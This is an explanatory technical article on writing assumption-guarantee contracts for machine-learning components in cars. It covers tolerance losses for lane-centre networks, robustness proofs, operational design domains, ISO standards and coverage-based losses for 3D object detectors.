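# Contract-based specification of machine-learning components in safety-critical automotive systems

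## What a contract for a learned component has to say

Contract-based design specifies the parts of a machine so that separate teams, often in separate companies, can build them and still expect the whole to work. A component's contract consists of an assumption about its inputs and surroundings and a guarantee of what the component must deliver whenever that assumption holds.

Engineers developed contract-based specification for conventional software and electronics, where they decide what a part should do and then build it to do that. Cars now also carry learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most are neural networks, and they do jobs such as finding the lane in a camera image or estimating the distance to the car in front. Steering and braking can depend on their output, so a learned component needs a contract at least as much as a sensor does.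 But engineers do not program its behaviour directly. They choose training examples and a measure of error for training to reduce, and the resulting behaviour may not match the contract.

### Assumption and guarantee

A wheel-speed sensor supplies speed readings to the anti-lock brakes. A simple contract for one might state that the reported speed is within 1% of the true speed as long as the temperature stays between −40 and 150 °C. The temperature range is the assumption, and the accuracy of the reported speed is the guarantee. The 1% is the tolerance, written Δ, which is the largest deviation from the true value that the contract allows. A reading that is 2% off breaks the contract at 20 °C but not at 170 °C, where the assumption fails and the contract allows any reading.

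Real datasheets have the same structure, with more qualifications. Infineon's *XENSIV™ TMR wheel speed sensor for magnetic encoder application* (2026) first gives an operating range, including a chip temperature of −40 to 110 °C for 12,500 hours, or up to 170 °C for 500 hours. The product characteristics are valid only over that range. One of them limits jitter, the variation in the timing of the sensor's signal, to 0.15% at one standard deviation. This limit applies to timing rather than speed error, and individual periods can exceed it. If jitter is normally distributed, a sensor right at the limit will exceed 0.15% on about a third of its periods. Infineon also disclaims any legal guarantee of the characteristics, so they are guarantees only in the engineering sense.

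The idea of a contract goes back to the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, who proposed conditions that must hold before and after a program runs. *Contract-Based Design of Embedded Systems Integrating Nominal Behavior and Safety* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2015) explains how contracts help the car industry. Suppose a system must respond to an event after 10 to 14 milliseconds and consists of two parts that run one after the other. If one maker guarantees 5 to 8 milliseconds and the other 5 to 6, an engineer can add up the figures and see that the system will comply, without looking inside either part. A carmaker can also replace a part without re-validating the complete system, provided the new part assumes no more and guarantees no less than the old one.

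Contracts matter because carmakers build little of a car alone. Many suppliers contribute to a single function, they often hide the inside of a part from the customer to protect trade secrets, and teams reuse parts from earlier projects without always knowing what the original developers assumed. The contract is the only description of the part that both supplier and customer can see and check.

A supplier can promise only a relation between what enters its own part and what leaves it. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of an airbag. The system architect wants the ignition command within 25 milliseconds of a crash. The maker of the airbag controller can't promise that, because it doesn't know how fast another supplier's crash sensor is, but it can promise a command within 5 milliseconds of the sensor's signal.

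A contract is awkward to write for a learned component that reads camera images, because the useful guarantee concerns the physical world, such as the actual distance to the car in front, while the component receives only an image. Kaiser and colleagues note that specifying accuracy can require an "omniscient external observer" who knows the true physical value. The architect takes that role when writing the specification. When engineers train and test a camera network, the closest substitute is often a person who labels images by drawing boxes on them.

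A guarantee can also have more than one level. In an example from the same article, a motor controller should keep speed within ±5% of the target for comfort, but the vehicle becomes unstable only beyond ±20%. Exceeding only the tighter limit is therefore a quality problem rather than a hazard. Safety engineers can also allow for faulty readings by requiring that either the current sensor is accurate to within 10% or a diagnostic block marks its reading as invalid within 10 milliseconds. Such a block is a monitor, a simpler and usually non-learned component that checks another component's output and can suppress or replace it.

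### How training produces a component

Learned components are usually built by supervised learning, which *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes for engineers in aviation, rail and cars. Someone collects inputs, such as road images, and gives each one a label, the value recorded as correct. A network computes a prediction for each input. A loss function turns the predictions and labels into one number, and training adjusts the network's parameters step by step to reduce that number. Engineers then evaluate the trained network on examples kept out of training, using a metric that may differ from the loss.

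For outputs that are quantities, such as a distance, a standard loss is mean squared error:

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (prediction − label)²

Here N is the number of examples and the sum runs over all of them. Because of the square, an error of 2 metres adds four times as much to the sum as an error of 1 metre. The formula doesn't contain Δ. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) contrasts mean squared error, which is meant to bring every prediction close to its label, with a tolerance, for instance from "the quality contract between car makers and their suppliers", which only requires the prediction to stay within a range.

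The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the specification of a learned component, in place of the written specification that other components have. The examples are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image, so safety depends on the network responding acceptably to inputs that fall between them. A contract supplies the missing written specification, but the component then has two specifications, the contract and the training data, and nothing in the training process ensures that they are consistent.

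### Why a low loss is not a verification result

Verification means showing that a part meets its specification. A low loss at the end of training is good news of a more limited kind. Delseny and colleagues separate three errors that the learning process introduces:

- Approximation error: the family of functions that the engineers chose may contain nothing close to the true relation.
- Estimation error: the training examples are only a sample, so the best fit to them may be a poor fit elsewhere.
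- Optimisation error: the search may stop at a mediocre solution.

A low training loss is evidence that the model family was rich enough and that the search went well, but it isn't evidence about images outside the training set, which the contract also covers.

A second problem is that a network can lower its average loss by doing very well on common cases and badly on rare ones. The National Academies describe this as the normal tendency of machine learning. But a contract's guarantee applies to every condition its assumption includes. If the assumption includes heavy rain, the network must meet the guarantee in heavy rain, even if only one training image in fifty shows it.

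The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label, and labels can be wrong because annotators sometimes leave out a box or put it in the wrong place. A network that reproduced every label, mistakes included, would have a loss of zero. A network can also get the right answers for a bad reason. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Its loss could have been very low on any data where the bears appeared in snow and the dogs did not.

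Engineers can use mathematical proof to verify some conventional software, but the National Academies found this mostly out of reach for large neural networks as of 2025. Formal methods could certify that certain narrowly defined changes to an image do not affect the output, but they did not scale to large, deep networks. It is also unclear how to express a property as basic as "there is a car in this image" in terms of pixels. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, and the choice of what to count in the test matters a great deal.

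### Guarantee, loss and metric

The guarantee, the training loss and the evaluation metric are easy to confuse. The guarantee is a condition that the component's output must meet in every case the assumption covers, or in all but a stated share of those cases. The training loss is the number that the optimiser reduces, and the evaluation metric is the number people use to judge the trained model. The three can rank the same two models differently, even on as few as ten images.

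Suppose two networks estimate the distance to the car in front, and the contract allows an error of up to 1 metre. Network A is off by 0.2 metres on nine images and by 2 metres on the tenth. Network B is off by 0.8 metres on all ten. The loss is mean squared error, and the metric is mean absolute error, the average size of the error.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss (mean squared error) | 0.436 m² | 0.64 m² |
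| Evaluation metric (mean absolute error) | 0.38 m | 0.8 m |
| Images outside the 1 m tolerance | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Network A does better than B on both the loss and the metric, but only B satisfies the contract. The loss here is computed on the test images to keep the comparison simple. The last row gives the violation rate, which is the share of cases within the assumption in which the guarantee fails. It is 10% for A and zero for B.

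Small changes to the errors or the contract can change whether A or B ranks higher. If A's one bad miss were 3 metres instead of 2, its mean squared error would rise to 0.936 and B would have the lower loss, but A would still have the lower mean absolute error and its violation rate would not change. If instead the contract allowed an error of only half a metre, B would violate it on every image and A still on just one. The two upper rows would stay the same, since neither formula contains Δ.

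The mathematical link between loss and guarantee is weak. By Markov's inequality, the share of cases with an error above a tolerance Δ can't exceed the mean squared error divided by Δ². For network A, this gives an upper bound of 43.6%, while the true share is 10%. Lowering the bound to one case in 10,000 with a tolerance of 1 metre would require a mean squared error of 0.0001 m², which corresponds to a typical error of 1 centimetre, a hundredth of the tolerance in the contract. The bound would hold only for the examples used to compute the average, or for cases that occur in the same proportions.

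Engineers don't train directly on the violation rate because training requires knowing which small adjustments would improve the predictions, and the violation rate doesn't provide this. If a prediction moves from 2 metres off to 1.9 metres off, the count of violations stays the same, so the optimiser has no direction to follow. Mean squared error provides a direction for every example that isn't already perfect. This makes it useful for training, but it doesn't measure conformance, which is the property that the component's actual outputs stay within what the contract allows.

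### The operational design domain

For the wheel-speed sensor, the assumption was mostly a range of temperatures. For automated driving, it is usually an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the usual reference for levels of driving automation, and adds that an ODD's restrictions may concern the environment, geography or time of day. The National Academies give the example of a system designed only for freeways, in daytime and good weather.

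Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to operate safely inside the ODD, detect when the ODD's conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to the driver. If the developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, they may have to restrict them further. In contract terms, they keep the guarantee by narrowing the assumption, so the system works in fewer places.

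An operational design domain (ODD) is a much looser assumption than a temperature range, though. A thermometer can check a temperature, but checking for fog may take a camera and another learned component, and the National Academies warn that errors in this check can threaten safety. An ODD also restricts the driving conditions rather than the images the component receives. "Freeway, daytime, good weather" still allows a mattress on the road, a new kind of vehicle, or a truck that hides half of the car ahead. These cases all satisfy the assumption, so the guarantee covers them even if the training data contained nothing similar.

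The operational design domain (ODD) doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, but the rate at which a component violates its contract depends on that. A network that fails on one image in a thousand in a test set of mostly dry roads may fail far more often in a wet November, even though the ODD covers both dry and wet roads.

### The standards in force

The three most relevant documents here come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, whose next edition includes *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and assumes that engineers have fully specified the intended behaviour. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards from insufficient specification or performance of a function, even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road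 vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors or extends both for AI elements in road vehicles.

All three are due to change. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of ISO 26262 Part 8 on 14 October 2026 and has marked ISO 21448 for revision. A multi-part ISO 8800 series is at an earlier stage. The project for its general requirements, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, dates from 7 October 2026.

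### What to ask of any such contract

Some grounds for choosing the tolerance Δ are better than others. Engineers can work backwards from the vehicle, asking how large an error in lane position can be before a tyre crosses the line, which connects the tolerance to harm. A figure in a purchasing agreement may reflect little more than what an earlier supplier managed.

Training with mean squared error does not target the tolerance Δ. A tolerance loss, which is zero while the prediction is within Δ of the label and grows outside that range, at least includes it. Engineers can also legitimately train with an ordinary loss and check the tolerance afterwards, but then the test is the only evidence that the component meets the tolerance.

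The contract also has to say what evidence shows that the guarantee holds. This could be a proof, a count of violations on fresh data, or a monitor that catches the network's errors. The evidence has to show that the guarantee holds for the true value, not just the label, across the whole operational design domain (ODD), with a failure rate no higher than the contract allows. A thousand test images without a violation are useful, but they can't establish a failure rate of one in a million.

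## A lane-centre network trained to a tolerance

In 2019 Cheng, then at the German arm of the car-parts supplier DENSO, proposed putting the contract's tolerance into the loss function, so that the network would be trained to meet the contract. Cheng called the idea "an initial step towards a rigorous and contract-driven methodology" and planned to take it to standards bodies.

The paper's example is a network that takes a road image and returns the horizontal position, in pixels, of the centre of the car's own lane. In this approach, known as direct perception, a network estimates the few quantities a driving function needs from the image, such as road curvature or the distance to the car ahead, without first identifying everything in the scene.

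### Two sources of tolerance

Cheng gives labelling error as a second source for the tolerance Δ, besides the quality contract between carmaker and supplier. In very preliminary trials, two consecutive attempts to mark the lane centre on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels, especially when the annotator had to decide quickly. It makes little sense to penalise a network for missing a label by 8 pixels if the annotator would have missed it by 10 on a second attempt.

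Annotators are about as imprecise in at least one other task. In *Generative Model-Based Loss to the Rescue*, Wang, Mueller and colleagues (2020) asked five people to mark the joints of a hand on ten depth images. The marks lay 7.3 pixels from their average position for the fingertips and wrist, and 10.4 pixels for the less obvious joints.

Cheng uses a single Δ for both sources, but they have opposite consequences for the contract. The contract limits the prediction's distance from the true lane centre, while the loss only measures its distance from the label. If the prediction is within 10 pixels of the label and the label is within 10 pixels of the truth, the prediction can still be 20 pixels from the truth. Labelling error therefore uses up part of the contract's tolerance. If the contract allows 10 pixels and the labels are accurate to 3, the network has to stay within 7 pixels of the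 label. If the labels are only accurate to 10, the network has to match them exactly. The engineers then need better labels, for instance from several annotators or a more precise sensor, because a different loss function won't help.

Two marks 10 pixels apart also don't show how far either one is from the true lane centre. The centre could lie halfway between them, or both marks could be about 30 pixels too far left because the annotator misread a worn line.

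### The tolerance loss

Cheng's loss measures how far a prediction lies outside the allowed range, squares that distance and averages over the training examples:

excess = max(0, |prediction − label| − Δ)

tolerance loss = (1/N) × Σ excess²

Suppose Δ is 10 pixels and the label is 640. A prediction of 645 is within the tolerance and adds nothing to the sum. A prediction of 653 is off by 13 pixels, 3 more than the contract allows, so it adds 3² = 9. Mean squared error would add 25 for the first prediction and 169 for the second. With Δ = 0, the excess is the size of the error, and the tolerance loss becomes mean squared error. If a network has several outputs, each can have its own Δ. Cheng also shows how to write the formula with built-in TensorFlow operations, so engineers can add it to an existing training program with few other changes.

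Statisticians had used almost the same loss for decades. *GRED* (2013), a paper on reconstructing 3D shapes from noisy images, traces it to Vladimir Vapnik's 1995 work on support vector regression. That method fits a curve with a tube of width ε on either side and ignores every data point inside the tube. The method's epsilon-insensitive loss, max(0, |error| − ε), grows linearly outside the tube, whereas Cheng squares the excess. Squaring isn't new either, and *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025), an overview, lists both versions among the ordinary losses for regression.

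Cheng doesn't cite this earlier work. In support vector regression, people usually adjust ε until the fit is good. Cheng's proposal is new in taking Δ from a contract that exists before training starts.

With the dead zone, only examples outside the tolerance influence training, which Cheng describes as an emphasis on the worst case. The drawback is that training stops improving a prediction once it reaches the edge of the allowed range. A prediction 9.9 pixels from its label counts as perfect, but the same network may be 10.5 pixels off on a slightly different image. Training with mean squared error keeps moving the prediction towards the label, which tends to leave some margin.

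Engineers can get that margin back by training with a smaller Δ than the contract's, and they gain a useful bound as well. Suppose the contract allows 10 pixels and they train with a Δ of 5. Every prediction that violates the contract then exceeds the training tolerance by more than 5 pixels, so it adds more than 25 to the sum. The share of violations therefore can't be larger than the loss divided by 25. Take a network that is 4 pixels off on every image. From its mean squared error of 16, Markov's inequality shows only that at most 16% of the images violate the contract. Its tolerance loss with a Δ of 5 is zero, which shows that none of them do. (Both bounds apply to the images used to compute the loss, and both treat the labels as true.)

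This bound does not hold if the training Δ equals the contract's, because a prediction can then violate the contract slightly while adding almost nothing to the loss.

### A lower loss with more violations

Suppose the contract allows an error of 10 pixels and the engineers also set Δ to 10 in the loss. Network A is 12 pixels off on all 100 test images. Network B is exactly right on 99 images and 100 pixels off on the other. A exceeds the tolerance by 2 pixels on every image, so its tolerance loss is 2², or 4. B exceeds it by 90 pixels on one image, so its loss is 90²/100, or 81.

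| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance loss, squared (Δ = 10) | 4 | 81 |
| Tolerance loss, linear (Δ = 10) | 2 | 0.9 |
| Mean squared error | 144 | 100 |
| Images outside the tolerance | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The squared tolerance loss is much lower for A than for B, although A violates the contract on every image. Subtracting 10 pixels removes most of each of A's errors but only a tenth of B's large one, and squaring then magnifies the difference. Mean squared error ranks the networks correctly, even without Δ. The linear tolerance loss also ranks B first here, but it would rank A first if B's single miss were larger than 210 pixels.

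A is arguably safer, because an error of 100 pixels might steer the car towards the next lane, while a passenger might never notice an error of 12. If the carmaker cares about this difference, the contract is incomplete, because it counts each error as one violation. A better contract would have two levels, like the motor controller's separate limits for comfort and stability. It could require an error of at most 10 pixels on 99% of images and at most 50 pixels on all images. A would then fail the first requirement and B the second.

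A's fault could also be easy to repair. If all its errors are 12 pixels to the right, moving every output 2 pixels to the left makes it conform on all 100 images, and further training would probably produce that correction. So the example shows only that an engineer can't tell from the tolerance loss which of two trained networks violates the contract less often, not that training with this loss leads to networks like A.

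A network whose tolerance loss is exactly zero has no contract violations on the examples used to compute the loss, measured against their labels. A loss above zero does not indicate how often the network violates the contract. For example, a network that is 10.1 pixels off everywhere has a loss of only 0.01 but a violation rate of 100%.

A low tolerance loss doesn't ensure a small ordinary error either. In *Learning from Interval Targets*, Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025) studied training data that give only a lower and an upper limit for each answer, and one of their methods uses the same kind of loss. They proved that one network can have a lower tolerance loss than another but a larger average error. They also showed that the tolerance loss never exceeds the ordinary loss it comes from.

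### Extending the tolerance to nearby inputs

Even a loss of zero covers only the training images. Cheng therefore extends the loss to inputs close to them, where closeness depends on how the network processes an image.

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first layers handle something close to raw pixels. Later layers produce features, numbers that summarise larger patterns in the image. The robust version of the loss applies a disturbance to the features, in four steps:

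1. Run a training image through the network up to a chosen inner layer and record its features there.
2. Replace each feature with a range that extends by κ above and below the recorded value.
3. Pass these ranges through the remaining layers, which gives a lowest and a highest output.
4. Compare this output range with the tolerance range, from label − Δ to label + Δ, and penalise the part that lies outside.

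The third step is simple arithmetic. Suppose the one remaining layer computes 200a − 100b + 300 from two features, a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the prediction is 450 pixels. With κ = 0.01, a can range from 0.99 to 1.01 and b from 0.49 to 0.51. The lowest output, from the smallest a and the largest b, is 447, and the highest is 453. If the label is 442 and Δ is 10, the tolerance range runs from 432 to 452. The prediction is inside this range, so the plain tolerance loss is zero, but the highest output is 1 pixel above it, which the robust loss penalises.

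When several layers remain, this method treats the features in each layer as if they could vary independently, so the computed output range may be wider than the network's true range. The computed range includes every possible output, so a proof based on it is sound, but some networks will be penalised for outputs they cannot produce.

For the fourth step, Cheng gives an example with an output range of [−2, 5.5] and a tolerance range of [−1, 4]. Two parts of the output range fall outside the tolerance, from −2 to −1 and from 4 to 5.5. The penalty is the sum of the distances from the midpoint of each part to the nearest edge of the tolerance range. This is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, which is also half the combined length of the two parts. The complete training loss squares the penalty for each example and averages the results.

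If κ is zero, the output range shrinks to a single prediction and the robust loss becomes the plain tolerance loss. If Δ is also zero, the tolerance loss becomes mean squared error. Cheng suggests training in the reverse order, starting with mean squared error, then using the tolerance loss, and then increasing κ.

Earlier work on provable robustness mostly dealt with classification and perturbed individual pixels. Cheng starts from a later layer because tracking ranges through a whole deep network is slow and makes them very wide, while a late layer is only a few steps from the output. Also, small independent changes to pixels are a poor description of an event such as image distortion, which a change in the features might capture. But κ has no obvious physical meaning. A carmaker can ask for a system that works in light rain, but nobody can say offhand whether light rain changes a feature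 by 0.01 or by 5.

### What a robust loss of zero guarantees

Cheng proves that a robust loss of zero on the whole training set also constrains the network's output on images it has never seen. If each of an image's features at the chosen layer is within κ of the corresponding feature of some training image, the output is within Δ of that training image's label.

This proves something about unseen images, which testing can't do. But the proof applies only to images whose features are close to those of a training example, and Cheng says it is not enough to assure quality elsewhere in the operational design domain (ODD). Cheng doesn't report how many road images are close enough. Engineers could estimate this by running new images through the network and counting those that qualify, and a monitor could in principle make the same check on each image while the car is driving.

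The proof also bounds the output around the training image's label, which may be the wrong answer for the new image. Suppose the network confuses a tar seam with a lane marking, so that a new road with its lane centre at 700 pixels produces almost the same features as a training image labelled 600. The theorem then guarantees an output between 590 and 610, which violates the contract by at least 80 pixels. Ruling this out requires showing that images with similar features have similar lane centres, which is much of what a carmaker wanted to know.

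The guarantee also requires the loss to be zero, and Cheng remarks that in practice the loss never approaches zero. However, the proof works for one training image at a time, so if half of the training images have a robust loss of zero, the guarantee holds around that half, whatever the total loss. A supplier could therefore report the share of training images with zero robust loss, which would be far more informative to a carmaker than the average loss. The paper doesn't give this share either.

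### The experiment on highway images

Cheng tested the method on a public dataset from TuSimple, a self-driving truck company. TuSimple (2024) lists 6,408 annotated images of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each with two to four clearly marked lanes. The annotations give the positions of the lane markings, so Cheng wrote a script to derive the lane centre. At a fixed height in the image, it averages the horizontal positions of the nearest marking on each side. The script leaves out images in which it can't find two suitable markings. It also duplicates images in which the lane centre is at least 100 pixels from the image centre, so that these rarer cases have more influence on training.

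Both choices affect what a contract for this network could guarantee. Its assumption would have to include something like "a clear marking is visible on both sides", since the network was trained only on such images. Cheng also cut off the sky, removed the colour and reduced the rest of each image to a quarter of its width, so a tolerance of 10 pixels in the original corresponds to 2.5 pixels in the network's input. If a lane 3.7 metres wide spans 600 pixels of the original at that height, 10 pixels is about 6 centimetres on the road and 80 pixels is about half a metre.

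Cheng first trained 20 baseline networks, which differed only in their random starting values, for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) each. Cheng then trained the best six for another 10 epochs with the robust loss, using Δ = 10 pixels and κ = 0.01 at a layer near the output. On average, the networks performed about as well afterwards as before.

To compare robustness, Cheng attacked each network before and after the extra training with the fast gradient sign method. This method determines whether brightening or darkening each pixel would move the output further, then changes all pixels by the same small step ε (not the ε of support vector regression). For images that the network had originally predicted perfectly, Cheng recorded the smallest step that shifted the output by 80 pixels. The extra training made little difference for some networks, such as model 2, but in others, such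 as models 1 and 6, a large share of the images needed a bigger step than before.

The robust networks trained for 40 epochs in total and the baselines for 30, so some of the improvement could come from longer training. Cheng reports no comparison in which the same six networks got 10 more epochs with mean squared error. The experiment also introduced Δ and κ together. Cheng doesn't report a network trained with the tolerance loss alone, so the results don't show whether putting the contract's number into the loss helps by itself.

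The measure of success also used a shift of 80 pixels, eight times the contract's tolerance, so a network could do well on it even if a much weaker disturbance pushed its output past the 10-pixel tolerance. The attack takes a single step, and multi-step attacks can often succeed with smaller changes. Cheng doesn't report how often the networks stayed within 10 pixels on new images, which is the figure a carmaker would ask for first. The paper calls for tests on more datasets and with other layers and values of Δ and κ.

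Pixel errors alone are not enough to show that a lane-centre network supports safe driving. TuSimple's accuracy scores became the usual measure of lane detection, but according to *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, researchers had not adequately studied whether the scores are valid for actual driving.

### Later tests of tolerance losses

*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) extended the tolerance to networks that draw boxes around objects, and other researchers have turned whole logical formulas into losses. The more direct tests of a tolerance loss on numerical outputs come from outside driving and have had mixed results.

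Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Remote physiological signal recovery with efficient spatio-temporal modeling*, trained a network to recover a person's pulse from video of the face. Their best loss was the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. Adding a dead zone of 0.1 raised the mean error in heart rate from 0.34 to 0.53 beats per minute on one dataset and from 1.71 to 1.90 on another. They suspect that the dead zone makes the network concentrate on examples with large errors at the expense of overall accuracy. This is weak evidence against a contractual tolerance because the dead zone applied to errors in the pulse wave, whereas the evaluation measured errors in the heart rate computed from it.

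A varying tolerance did much better than a constant one in work on protein structures. In *Protein quality assessment with a loss function designed for high-quality decoys*, Roy and Ben-Hur (2023) trained a network to predict how closely a computed structure matches the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because accuracy matters mainly for the good structures, they allowed an error of 0.45 for the worst ones and only 0.01 for those above 0.8. The correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.90, compared with 0.63 for a constant tolerance of 0.2 and 0.65 for an ordinary squared loss. Without a first round of training with plain absolute error, the correlation for the varying tolerance was 0.70.

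A car contract could also use a varying tolerance, for instance by allowing a larger distance error for a vehicle 100 metres ahead than for one at 10 metres. But training with a tighter tolerance for the important cases may not make the network correspondingly more precise there. It did not in Roy and Ben-Hur's work, where the tolerance in the loss was 45 times wider for the worst structures than for the best, but the spread of the predictions was similar at all quality levels.

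The hand-tracking network of Wang and colleagues is the best example of a tolerance based on labelling error, and it uses the same squared formula as Cheng's. The labels in one of their datasets had a systematic error that implied fingers about 43 millimetres thick. Wang and colleagues ignored deviations of up to 25 millimetres from the label and added a second loss that compared a model of the hand with the depth image. The predicted joints then lay a median of 11.7 millimetres from the measured surface of the hand, compared with 22.0 millimetres for a leading network that had learned to reproduce the faulty labels. They didn't test the 25-millimetre tolerance separately, and the second loss probably accounts for much of the improvement. The tolerance allows a prediction to differ from a wrong label, but the network needs another source of information to correct the error.

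None of these four papers measured how often the output stayed within the tolerance. They report correlations, average errors or median distances, so Cheng's central idea, that a loss containing Δ helps a network to meet a contract containing Δ, has still not been tested directly. A direct test would need few resources. Engineers could train the same network three times for the same duration, using mean squared error, a loss with the contract's Δ and a loss with half that Δ, and then count the violations on new, carefully labelled images.

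Pukdee and colleagues found that a tolerance loss and its variants generally work best when the true value could be anywhere in the allowed range. When the true value is known to lie near the middle, ordinary training on the midpoint does better. In a tolerance contract, the midpoint is the label. If a supplier has accurate labels and a contract that allows 10 pixels of error, a tolerance loss discards accurate information, and the supplier is probably better off training with an ordinary loss and counting violations afterwards. The case for a tolerance loss is stronger when the labels are 10 pixels off, but then the supplier can't honestly promise the carmaker accuracy within 10 pixels.

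## Object detectors whose boxes must enclose the object

The lane-centre network had a symmetric tolerance because an error of 10 pixels to the left is about as bad as one to the right, but an object detector needs a one-sided tolerance. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian or other car, and the motion planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, treats the space outside the boxes as free. A slightly oversized box makes the car keep a little more distance than it needs to, but if a box leaves out part of a pedestrian, the planner may send the car through that part.

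Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the labelled box. They assume that the planner adds no margin. They also wrote the safety argument as logical formulas and tried to derive its conclusion with a theorem prover. The proof failed until they added the premise that the label encloses the pedestrian. This requirement is easier to meet than the lane-centre network's need for accurate labels, because annotators can draw boxes larger than the pedestrian. A predicted box that contains such a label also contains the pedestrian.

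### Intersection over union and over ground truth

The usual measure of a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Intersection over ground truth (IoGT) divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone:

IoU = area(predicted ∩ true) / area(predicted ∪ true)

IoGT = area(predicted ∩ true) / area(true)

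IoGT is the share of the object that the prediction covers, so it equals 1 exactly when the prediction encloses the object. Take a car that is 2 metres wide and 4 metres long, seen from above, and two predictions for it:

| Prediction | IoU | IoGT | Part of the car outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m × 4 m, shifted sideways by 0.2 m | 0.82 | 0.90 | a strip of 0.2 m × 4 m |
| 2.4 m × 4.8 m, centred on the car | 0.69 | 1.00 | none |

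The unsafe box has the higher IoU. Benchmarks also use IoU to decide whether a detection is correct, and a common threshold for cars, from the KITTI driving dataset, is 0.7. At that threshold the shifted box counts as a correct detection, while the enclosing box counts as a false alarm and the car counts as missed. Mean average precision, the standard summary score for detectors, is computed using thresholds of this kind.

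### A loss whose zero value fixes the margin

*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) extends the tolerance loss from a single number to a whole box. The network, PIXOR, reads lidar (laser scanner) points. For each 40-centimetre square of ground, it outputs the probability that a car is there and six numbers for the car's position, size and heading. The loss for a square containing a car is zero if the probability is above the detection threshold and each of the six numbers is within its own tolerance of the label. Cheng applies this loss only in a critical area near the vehicle, 30 by 30 metres in the experiment, because missing a car farther away poses no immediate danger.

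A box can have zero loss and still cut off part of the car, for instance if it is 10 centimetres too far left. But zero loss limits all the errors at once, and Cheng proves how large a margin then guarantees enclosure. The margin on each side is the sum of two parts:

- The position part is √(δx² + δy²), where δx and δy are the tolerances for the centre of the box.
- The size and heading part, for the front and back, is ½ × (W sin α + L cos α − predicted length). W and L are the largest width and length that zero loss permits, and α is the permitted heading error that makes the result largest. The formula for the left and right sides swaps W and L and subtracts the predicted width.

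Suppose a predicted box measures 2 by 4 metres, and the tolerances are 10 centimetres in each direction for position, 2% for size and 10 degrees for heading. To enclose the object, the box must be extended by 0.50 metres on each side and 0.33 metres at each end, to 3.0 by 4.7 metres. About two thirds of the extra width comes from the heading tolerance, because rotating a long car moves its ends sideways. A supplier who wants narrower boxes should therefore tighten the heading tolerance first.

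The step after the network can undo this guarantee. PIXOR often produces several overlapping boxes for one car, and the standard procedure keeps the most confident box and deletes the others, possibly including the one the proof covers. Cheng instead draws a new box around all of them. Up to 20 boxes can belong to one car. The new box could be 60% wider and 30% longer than the most confident box in a prototype that Cheng calls "admittedly non-optimal".

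The proof is sound, but the experiment gives little evidence that the new loss helps. For a very small feature disturbance and a tolerance of 0.01 on each output, some networks trained with PIXOR's ordinary loss already had a robust loss of zero, so the new loss could not reduce it further. Cheng doesn't report how often the enlarged boxes enclosed cars in new recordings.

### Rewarding coverage during training

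Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, put coverage into the loss directly. They require the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and to be no farther away than the object. The far side of the object may stick out, because the vehicle can't hit it first. The group later named these conditions "uncompromising spatial constraints" (USC). The loss has two terms:

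loss = λ × (1 − IoGT) + (1 − λ) × accuracy loss

The IoGT term is zero whenever the box encloses the object, whatever the box's size. A box of 2.4 by 4.8 metres and one of 20 by 40 metres both have an IoGT of 1. Liao and colleagues point out that a detector could meet the safety requirement by placing every box just in front of the vehicle, which would then be unable to move. The accuracy loss prevents this by penalising any departure from the label. It is also needed when the predicted box doesn't overlap the labelled one, because a small movement then leaves IoGT at zero and the IoGT term provides no gradient for training.

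But the accuracy loss also turns the requirement that boxes enclose the object into a preference. With λ at 0.2, the value used on real driving data, most of the weight is on matching the label. The IoGT term penalizes cutting off part of the object more than adding the same amount of empty space, but training can still produce boxes that cut part of the object off.

Liao and colleagues trained a camera-based detector from scratch on a small part of nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Accuracy rose more slowly and fluctuated more than with ordinary training but ended at a similar level, and the score for coverage and distance was much higher. Fine-tuning on simulated parking scenes gave a similar result. Liao and colleagues did not determine whether this training makes the vehicle as a whole safer.

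Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, provide some evidence that a detector score tracks collisions more closely when it includes the USC conditions. They compared several scores with the collision rate in a driving simulation, and the correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.93 for a score that includes those conditions. Their newer loss, ego-centric IoU, gives more weight to the parts of the object closest to the vehicle. For a car that extends from 8 to 12 metres ahead, the near end counts 2.25 times as much as the far end in the milder setting and about 5 times as much in the stronger one. Unlike IoGT, this measure falls when the box becomes too large.

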